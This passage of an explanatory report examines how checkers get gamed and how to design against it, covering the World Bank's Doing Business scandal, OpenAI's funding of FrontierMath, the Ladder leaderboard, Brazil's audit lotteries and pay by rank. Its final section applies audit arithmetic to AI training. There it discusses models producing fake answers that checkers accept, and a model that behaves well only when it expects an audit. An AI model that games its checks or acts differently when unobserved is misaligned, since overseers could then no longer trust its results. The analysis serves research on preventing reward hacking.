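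A few of the team's leaders then looked for data points that they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. One involved a Chinese law on loans secured against property, and experts disagreed about the law's effect. The leaders changed three data points in all, which raised China's score by nearly one point and put it back in 78th place.

This resembles p-hacking, since the team searched for defensible choices that gave the answer it wanted. A reader who checked how the team treated the Chinese law might have found it reasonable, but the team was wrong to reopen the question only for China, and only to raise its score.

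The investigators say Georgieva had a key role. They report that she thanked a senior manager for doing his "bit for multilateralism" and visited another manager's home to collect a copy of the revised report. Georgieva, who by 2021 led the International Monetary Fund, said in a statement to Devex that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*).

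Kim told the investigators that his staff might have mistaken his wish to know China's ranking for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no evidence that he had directly ordered improper changes, but thought his aides were probably trying to do what they believed he wanted. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then advising Georgieva, denied any part in revising it. The investigators didn't believe him, because emails and building records contradicted his account. One email showed him approving publication after receiving the three changes, but he said he didn't remember it.

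The evidence that the team changed the figures to help China is strong, but who was responsible remains disputed. The investigators also said their report shouldn't be read as accusing Chinese officials of misconduct. A checker can serve the people it judges without any of them doing anything improper, if its managers are anxious enough to please them.

In the 2020 edition, Jordan was due to top the list of most improved countries, with Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then in charge of the department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. Checks confirmed Jordan's data, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov said two officials in the Bank's Middle East department had pushed for the change, which they denied. Because he suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the people who supplied the data, he also had the team leave out three of the country's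 reforms, and he maintained that this was correct.

Saudi Arabia had bought a lot of advice from the Bank, some of it on topics that *Doing Business* measured. A better ranking would have made that advice look effective. Machen and colleagues call this an inherent conflict of interest and list it among the possible motives for the documented changes to the data. The link to the advisory contracts is an inference, and they don't show that Saudi Arabia paid for a better score.

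Staff had personal reasons to comply. Some were on short contracts and feared they would lose their jobs and, in some cases, their right to stay in the United States if they refused Djankov. Full-time staff described losing promotions after disagreeing with him. They reported their concerns to the department's management only after he had left.

The Bank had hired the investigators, so they had a client too. But Kim and Georgieva had both left the Bank by then, which probably made them easier to criticise. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021.

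### OpenAI and FrontierMath

AI developers also fund some of the tests used to judge their models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them all and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

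Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them. OpenAI's documented influence was over what people knew about the benchmark, not over anyone's score.

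OpenAI ran the test itself and said that o3 had solved 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score was legitimate but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test. In a discussion under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, and one reader advised getting that in writing.

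The economist Paul Romer resigned from the World Bank in January 2018, twelve days after he first made accusations about *Doing Business*, according to the Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads World Bank and IMF explained*. He is even harsher about FrontierMath in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, where he argues that hiding only the solutions to 50 problems was a sham, because OpenAI had the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Other developers did not have this advantage.

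He was right that those 50 problems gave weak protection, but his prediction that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently seems to have been wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discusses why its results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI wasn't involved in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest explanations. OpenAI may have given its models better tools or more computing time, or used a different set of problems.

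Later problems had better protection. Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, and kept both the questions and the solutions for 20 of its 48 problems from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions the company could see, they should have done better on those problems than on the held-out ones. These are the results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

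| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI hadn't received. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the held-out problems, for which OpenAI had the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

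These scores aren't good evidence that OpenAI used its access to raise them, but they can't rule it out, because the held-out problems may be easier or harder than the rest. A better test would compare OpenAI's models on both sets with those of rivals who had seen neither. If only OpenAI's models did unusually well on the problems OpenAI could see, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

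The arrangement continued after the controversy. Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* still said that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had exclusive access to some of the problems. Readers at least now know to ask which problems a score comes from.

### Would more distance make AI evaluators better?

Developers have a good argument against keeping evaluators fully independent of them, which is that an evaluator who refused all their help might have little to report. Outsiders may not know enough to write a hard test, and they may see a new model only after the public does. Epoch AI says that FrontierMath needed substantial resources and that it approached several possible funders before OpenAI provided money and technical expertise. Epoch AI also tested GPT-5.4 before release, which requires the developer's cooperation.

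Changing evaluators frequently also has a drawback. Duflo and colleagues suggest that random assignments should last longer than a year in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. This probably applies to AI companies, whose internal systems are complicated and change quickly.

A checker's access doesn't have to depend on the goodwill of the company being judged. Gujarat's auditors got into the plants because the state required an audit and could close a plant that didn't have one. The reform kept that access but took away the plant's power to choose and pay its auditor. AI evaluators usually have no such backing, so a developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model early. This gives developers a way to influence evaluators, though nothing in the FrontierMath record shows that OpenAI used it.

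Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Gujarat had required outside audits for more than a decade before the trial. Auditors had to be certified and could stay with a client only for a limited time, but their readings were still badly wrong. How much Illinois learns from its audits will probably depend on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone rechecks their work.

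Anthropic and OpenAI have gone in the other direction. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The pledges are too recent to show whether such evaluators stay independent. That will depend partly on whether they can publish without permission, who can remove them, and whether they can later take a job at the company.

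The Gujarat audits also suggest a reason to place evaluators inside the companies they check. Auditors spent about one day at each plant in each of three seasons, on dates arranged in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the visit. Someone who worked there all year would have been harder to fool. An evaluator inside an AI company might similarly learn about tests the company ran but never published, as long as the company kept letting her in.

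## How can a checker be designed for people who will try to game it?

Even an honest and independent checker is easy to game if people know exactly when it will check or what it will look at. Its designer can tell people less about their scores or the next test, make less depend on the result, punish anyone caught gaming it, or replace the test so often that old test papers don't help, though each option has drawbacks.

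### Publishing only clear improvements

Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers and its leaderboard shows the exact score of every entry. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone who knows nothing about the subject can climb it:

1. She submits many sets of random answers.
2. She keeps the sets that scored at least 50% and throws the rest away.
3. For each question, she gives the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

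Luck typically moves a random entry's score about 0.8 points above or below 50%, so the entries she keeps average about 50.6%. The majority vote adds up these tiny advantages. After 1,000 random entries, her combined entry would score about 61% on the leaderboard but 50% on new questions. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to prevent this.

The Ladder is an algorithm that shows contestants fewer scores. The organiser picks a step size, say one percentage point, and then handles each entry as follows:

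1. Score the entry on the hidden answers without showing the result.
2. Compare it with the contestant's best published score.
3. If it is more than one point higher, publish it, rounded to the nearest point.
4. If it isn't, show the old best score again.

A contestant whose best published score is 80% will still see 80% whether her next entry scores 62% or 80.7%. If it scores 81.3%, she will see 81%. Changing one answer at a time now tells her nothing, because each answer is worth only 0.025 percentage points.

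Random guessing doesn't help much either, because each published improvement makes the next one less likely. Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to the Ladder by combining only the entries that had raised the published score. The leaderboard's error was no larger than they would expect from the luckiest random entry. With 1,000 entries and 4,000 questions, that entry would score about 52.6%, so the error would be under 3 points instead of 11.

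If contestants send *k* entries and there are *n* hidden answers, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), while the error under ordinary scoring can grow with the square root of *k*. Going from a thousand entries to a million can therefore multiply the error under ordinary scoring by about 32, but it raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter. Halving that limit takes eight times as many hidden answers.

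This protection also hides small but real improvements from the contestants who make them. Someone who improves her program by 0.3 points at a time sees no change in her reported score until the fourth improvement. A smaller step would show her more, but would also leak more. Blum and Hardt's second version sets the step automatically. If there are 400 questions out of 4,000 that only one of the new entry and the old best gets right, the new entry needs a net gain of more than 20 questions. If there are only 40 such questions, it needs a net gain of 7.

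When Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 entries from a real Kaggle contest through this version, the rankings hardly changed. Among the final top ten, only the sixth and eighth places swapped. The contest had shown little overfitting in the first place, so this is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevented overfitting. Blum and Hardt also suggest that overfitting is often mild because contestants who ignore small changes in their scores are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

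A contestant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a contestant opens ten accounts, the organiser needs ten times as many answers. Blum and Hardt propose keeping one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

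### Hiding what the test will cover

The exam at the start of this report asked 20 questions on a syllabus of 200 topics. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 to a pupil, measured against the effort of studying. If she doesn't know what will come up, each topic has a 10% chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 1 on average. Whether she learns it depends on how hard she finds it:

| Cost of learning a topic | Topics learned if the exam is secret | Topics learned if the school announces the questions' topics |
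|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) considers whether police should tell drivers where they are patrolling. If there are plenty of police, or the fine is large compared with the benefit of speeding, keeping the locations secret makes drivers obey the limit everywhere. Otherwise, drivers will risk speeding when the locations are secret, and announcing them at least slows drivers down there. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), concludes that tests should be clearly defined for younger children and vaguer for more advanced students.

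Neither secrecy nor an announcement works well for a class with both kinds of pupil. The slower pupils learn nothing if the topics are secret, and the quicker ones learn 180 fewer topics if the school announces them. Lazear is also asking how to get pupils to learn, which is a different question from how informative their marks are. In the example, all the pupils get full marks if the school announces the topics, so a university can't tell them apart. If the topics are secret, the quicker pupils score 20 and the slower ones score zero. A teacher with a struggling class and a university admissions office could therefore reasonably want different exams.

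A school can also hide how much each kind of work will count. Suppose a teacher covers algebra and geometry, and only she knows which she finds easier to teach. If the school rewards both equally, she can spend most of her time on the easier one. The school could instead announce that a coin toss at the end of the year will decide which subject it pays for. If she spends all 40 of her hours on algebra, it pays her for 40 hours or none, but if she spends 20 on each subject, it pays her for 20 either way. Her average pay is the same, so if she dislikes risk she will move towards an even split.

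Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, find that opaque incentive schemes reduce gaming but make the worker's pay riskier. Under some conditions, an opaque scheme still beats any transparent one. An employer would presumably have to pay more to compensate for the risk.

The coin toss doesn't work on someone who cares only about her average pay. If she finds algebra even slightly easier, she will spend all 40 hours on it and accept the gamble. A company that faces many such tosses a year would probably do the same, because its luck would even out. Secrecy about exam topics doesn't have this weakness, since the pupil in the first example compared only averages and still learned the whole syllabus if learning took little enough effort.

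### Giving the score less weight than it deserves

Gaming grows with the stakes, so a college can reduce it by letting less depend on marks. Frankel and Kartik calculate how much less. In their main example, pupils' knowledge and gaming ability are independent, each with a variance of 1, and there is no noise. The college wants each pupil's scholarship to match her knowledge. It chooses a weight *w*, the amount the scholarship rises for each extra mark, and pupils game in proportion to *w*.

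When nothing depends on the marks, an extra mark indicates an extra point of knowledge, so the college begins with a weight of 1. Pupils respond by gaming, and in the next year's data an extra mark indicates only half a point. At a weight of *w*, it indicates 1/(1 + *w*²) points. The college cuts the weight to 0.5, gaming falls, and the new data justify a weight of 0.8. If the college keeps adjusting like this, the weight settles at 0.68, which is also the number of points an extra mark then indicates.

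Frankel and Kartik show that the college should go lower still, to 0.59. The table uses their formulas:

| Weight on marks | Variation in knowledge that marks explain | Average squared error in scholarships |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

At a weight of zero the marks are perfectly informative, but the college isn't using them. At 0.68 the college makes the best possible use of the marks it gets. Lowering the weight slightly from there makes that use almost no worse, and it reduces gaming, which immediately makes the marks more informative, so some reduction below 0.68 always helps.

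Once the pupils have sat the exam, the college has a reason to break its promise. The pupils gamed less because they expected a weight of 0.59, so their marks now justify a weight of 0.74, which would allocate this year's scholarships more accurately. But if pupils expect the college to break its promise, they will game more, and the college will end up back at a weight of 0.68.

A college with many rivals can hardly promise to discount exam marks. Pupils prepare for an exam because many colleges use it, so a single college that discounts the marks barely reduces gaming and judges its applicants less accurately than its competitors do. Frankel and Kartik therefore see a role for government or an agreement among colleges.

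The advice can also reverse if a college values whatever makes pupils good at preparing for exams, as recruiters might in the Brazilian study of the ENEM. The college in this example should give marks more weight than the data justify if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what it is looking for.

A designer with several kinds of data can give more weight to the kinds that are hardest to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should rely more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using, if the history is harder to change. Polymarket's averaged bitcoin price similarly gave less weight to the last few seconds.

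### Random audits and fines

Suppose a school gains 10 by falsifying its results. If an inspector catches it, it loses the 10 and pays a fine of 90. When the inspector audits a share *p* of schools at random, a school that cheats gains on average

*10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p*

This is negative when *p* is above 10%, so an audit rate above 10% deters any school that cares only about its average gain. A school that dislikes risk would stop cheating at a lower audit rate. With a fine of only 10, the inspector would have to audit more than half of all schools.

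These figures assume that every audit of a cheating school finds the cheating and leads to a fine. If only half do, the audit rate has to exceed 20%. An inspector can fine a school for altering answer sheets but not for drilling its pupils on old papers, because no rule forbids that. Audits therefore work better against tampering than against most gaming.

An inspector who can audit only 6% of schools deters none of them if she spreads the audits evenly. If she instead chose half the schools at random and announced that each of them had a 12% chance of an audit, she would deter that half. This is one reason to concentrate enforcement. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

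### Brazil's audit lotteries

Brazil's federal audit agency began choosing municipalities by lottery in 2003 and checking how they had spent federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits. For each one, headquarters decides what to inspect, and a team of 10 to 15 well-paid auditors spends one or two weeks in the town.

The agency also ran a randomised experiment on the threat of an audit. In May 2009 it drew 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual risk of an audit to 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. Zamboni and Litschig (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, designed the experiment with the agency and compared what the auditors then found in the two groups:

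| Activity | Effect of the higher audit risk |
|---|---|
| Buying goods and services | Share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points |
| Local health care | No detectable change, although service was often poor |
| Cash payments to poor families | No detectable change, because most people already followed the rules |

Zamboni and Litschig give two plausible reasons why health care didn't improve. Officials who rig a purchase can go to prison, whereas health workers who neglect their duties can at most lose their jobs. Rigged purchases also leave a paper trail, but if patients say a clinic was closed and the staff say it was open, an auditor can't prove who is right. The experiment covered only federal money and a temporary rise in the risk of an audit, so some officials may have stolen from other funds or waited until the risk fell.

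Experiencing an audit seems to have a smaller but lasting effect. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found 8% less corruption in municipalities that the lottery had drawn before than in those drawn for the first time, although both had faced the same chance of an audit. Mayors didn't know the exact odds, so an audit may have made the risk seem more real. News of audits also reduced corruption, by 7.5% for each additional audited neighbour in places with local media.

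An audit also made legal action against a municipality's officials 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of mayors' behaviour to the data and attributed 94% of the fall in corruption to the fear of prosecution and other consequences besides losing an election. The 94% estimate depends on the model, but it is consistent with the results on health care, where punishment was mild and unlikely.

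An 8% reduction still leaves most of the corruption in place. Avis and colleagues note that even guaranteed audits have limits, citing Benjamin Olken's experiment on village roads in Indonesia. About 24% of the money was missing under the usual audit risk of 4%. When villages knew they would be audited, the missing share fell by 8 percentage points.

Officials may also move their misconduct to areas that auditors don't check. Mayors who can't steal federal money might, for instance, give more jobs to their supporters. *Audits and Government Hiring Practices* (Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, 2020) found the opposite in Brazil, where audited municipalities later had about 12% fewer employees hired at the mayor's discretion, with no measurable loss of public services. But the paper also cites studies from other countries in which corruption did move elsewhere.

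Audits can also discourage useful work. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, found that Brazilian mayors who faced a higher audit risk asked for less money for infrastructure. Asking for less may prevent some theft, but it can also leave a town without infrastructure it needs.

The people who run a monitoring system can also undermine it. Zamboni and Litschig describe a programme in India in which a charity recorded whether nurses turned up at randomly chosen clinics. Absence fell at first, but after eighteen months the programme no longer had any effect because its administrators had undermined it.

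### Paying by rank on a new test

Fines don't suit a teacher who drills pupils on old papers, but a school system can make old papers useless as practice. However, it usually wants to compare results across years. If the average mark rises from 60 to 65, either the pupils know more or the paper was easier. To find out which, examiners repeat some questions or formats, and teachers can then coach pupils for whatever repeats. In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2011) cite two districts where, after high-stakes tests arrived, teachers stopped setting written compositions and had pupils look for mistakes in prepared passages instead.

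Their solution is to pay teachers by rank:

1. At the start of the year, group each pupil with others across the school system who have the same level of achievement and are in similar classes.
2. At the end of the year, give everyone the same test.
3. Find the share of her group that each pupil matched or beat.
4. Add up these shares for each teacher's pupils, and pay a bonus in proportion to the total.

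If a teacher's three pupils finish at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, their total is 1.5, and a bonus of £1,000 per point earns her £1,500. A pupil who started the year far behind can earn her as much as one who started ahead, because each is compared only with pupils who began at the same level.

Ranks don't depend on how hard the test is, so the system can use new questions in a new format every year. Officials also have less to corrupt, because there is no scale to adjust or pass mark to lower. Barlevy and Neal prove that under certain conditions the scheme leads teachers to put the right amount of effort into every pupil.

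Ranking alone doesn't prevent gaming, because coached pupils can still overtake the others if the questions are predictable. The protection comes from the new questions, which paying by rank makes practical. Ranks also can't show whether the whole system is improving, because half the pupils are always in the bottom half. Barlevy and Neal would measure that with a separate test that has no stakes, much like the audit tests described earlier. They acknowledge that their scheme doesn't address outright cheating or qualities that tests don't measure, such as curiosity. Teachers who compete for a bonus may also be less willing to share good lessons, although each has so many rivals that helping one colleague would barely reduce their own bonus.

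*Pay by Design* reports a field trial in which teachers on pay for percentile did better than teachers whose bonuses depended on their class's average score or average gain. The scheme raised scores by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, a little over half the benefit of small classes in Tennessee. This suggests that the pay formula gets better results from teachers than simpler ones do, but the trial didn't test whether new questions every year would stop coaching.

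### Secrecy and public scrutiny

A school that keeps its pay formula secret until the end of the year can pick the formula that favours the head teacher's friends, and the teachers can't tell whether it really chose at random.

Brazil avoids this problem by hiding very little. The rules are public, and the agency publishes its findings online. It draws the municipalities on television with the national lottery's machinery, and invites political parties and the press to watch. Nobody can predict the result. The Ladder also needs little secrecy. Its guarantee holds even if contestants know exactly how it works, so the organiser has to hide only the answers.

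A school system that never repeats a question can publish each exam paper as soon as the exam is over. Teachers and parents can then look for faulty questions, and the authority can drop those and recalculate the ranks. In Texas, publication helped teachers drill pupils because the questions changed so little from year to year. However, someone has to write new papers every year, and outsiders see the mistakes only after pupils have sat the exam.

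Publishing its formula in advance helps a college keep a promise to give marks less weight, because applicants can complain if it uses a different one.

### Do these designs work on AI systems in training?

Mayors in Brazil changed how they bought things after receiving a letter, before any auditor arrived. But a model in ordinary reinforcement learning changes only in response to the rewards its own answers receive, so a penalty that no answer receives does not change its behavior.

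The audit arithmetic still applies to average rewards. Suppose a fake answer earns 1 if it isn't audited and −9 if it is. If the developer audits a share *a* of answers, fakes earn 1 − 10*a* on average. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, they average 0.2. Training then favours honest attempts when the developer audits more than 8% of answers. On tasks the model can't yet do honestly, the developer has to audit more than 10% to make faking worse than failing.

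A developer can set the penalty as high as she likes, but large penalties don't make up for very rare audits as easily for her as they do for a government. If a model writes eight answers to each question and she audits 1% of the answers, about 92% of questions will have no audited answer. On those questions, training reinforces any fake answers the checker accepts. An occasional huge penalty may balance this on average, but it would probably make training erratic. The experiment by Moya and colleagues suggests that partial audits can work, at least when there is only one obvious way to cheat.

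Choosing which answers to audit after the model has written them should also help, because nothing in the question can then reveal whether an audit is coming. Brazil's auditors likewise choose what to audit after the money has been spent, and they examine the previous three or four years of spending.

The coin toss is less promising because it works on people who dislike risk, and ordinary training pushes up the average reward regardless of risk. The Ladder would also be a poor source of rewards, because most answers would get the same score and the model would learn nothing from them. It is better suited to developers who use a hidden test to choose between versions of a model.

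In training, a developer can do something much like giving the score less weight by stopping while the reward is still rising, before true quality starts to fall. She faces the same temptation as the college, because a little more training would raise the score she can report, and her competitors may not stop.

A model that can reason about its instructions might also respond to a warning about audits, as the mayors did. But if it behaves well because it expects an audit, it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.
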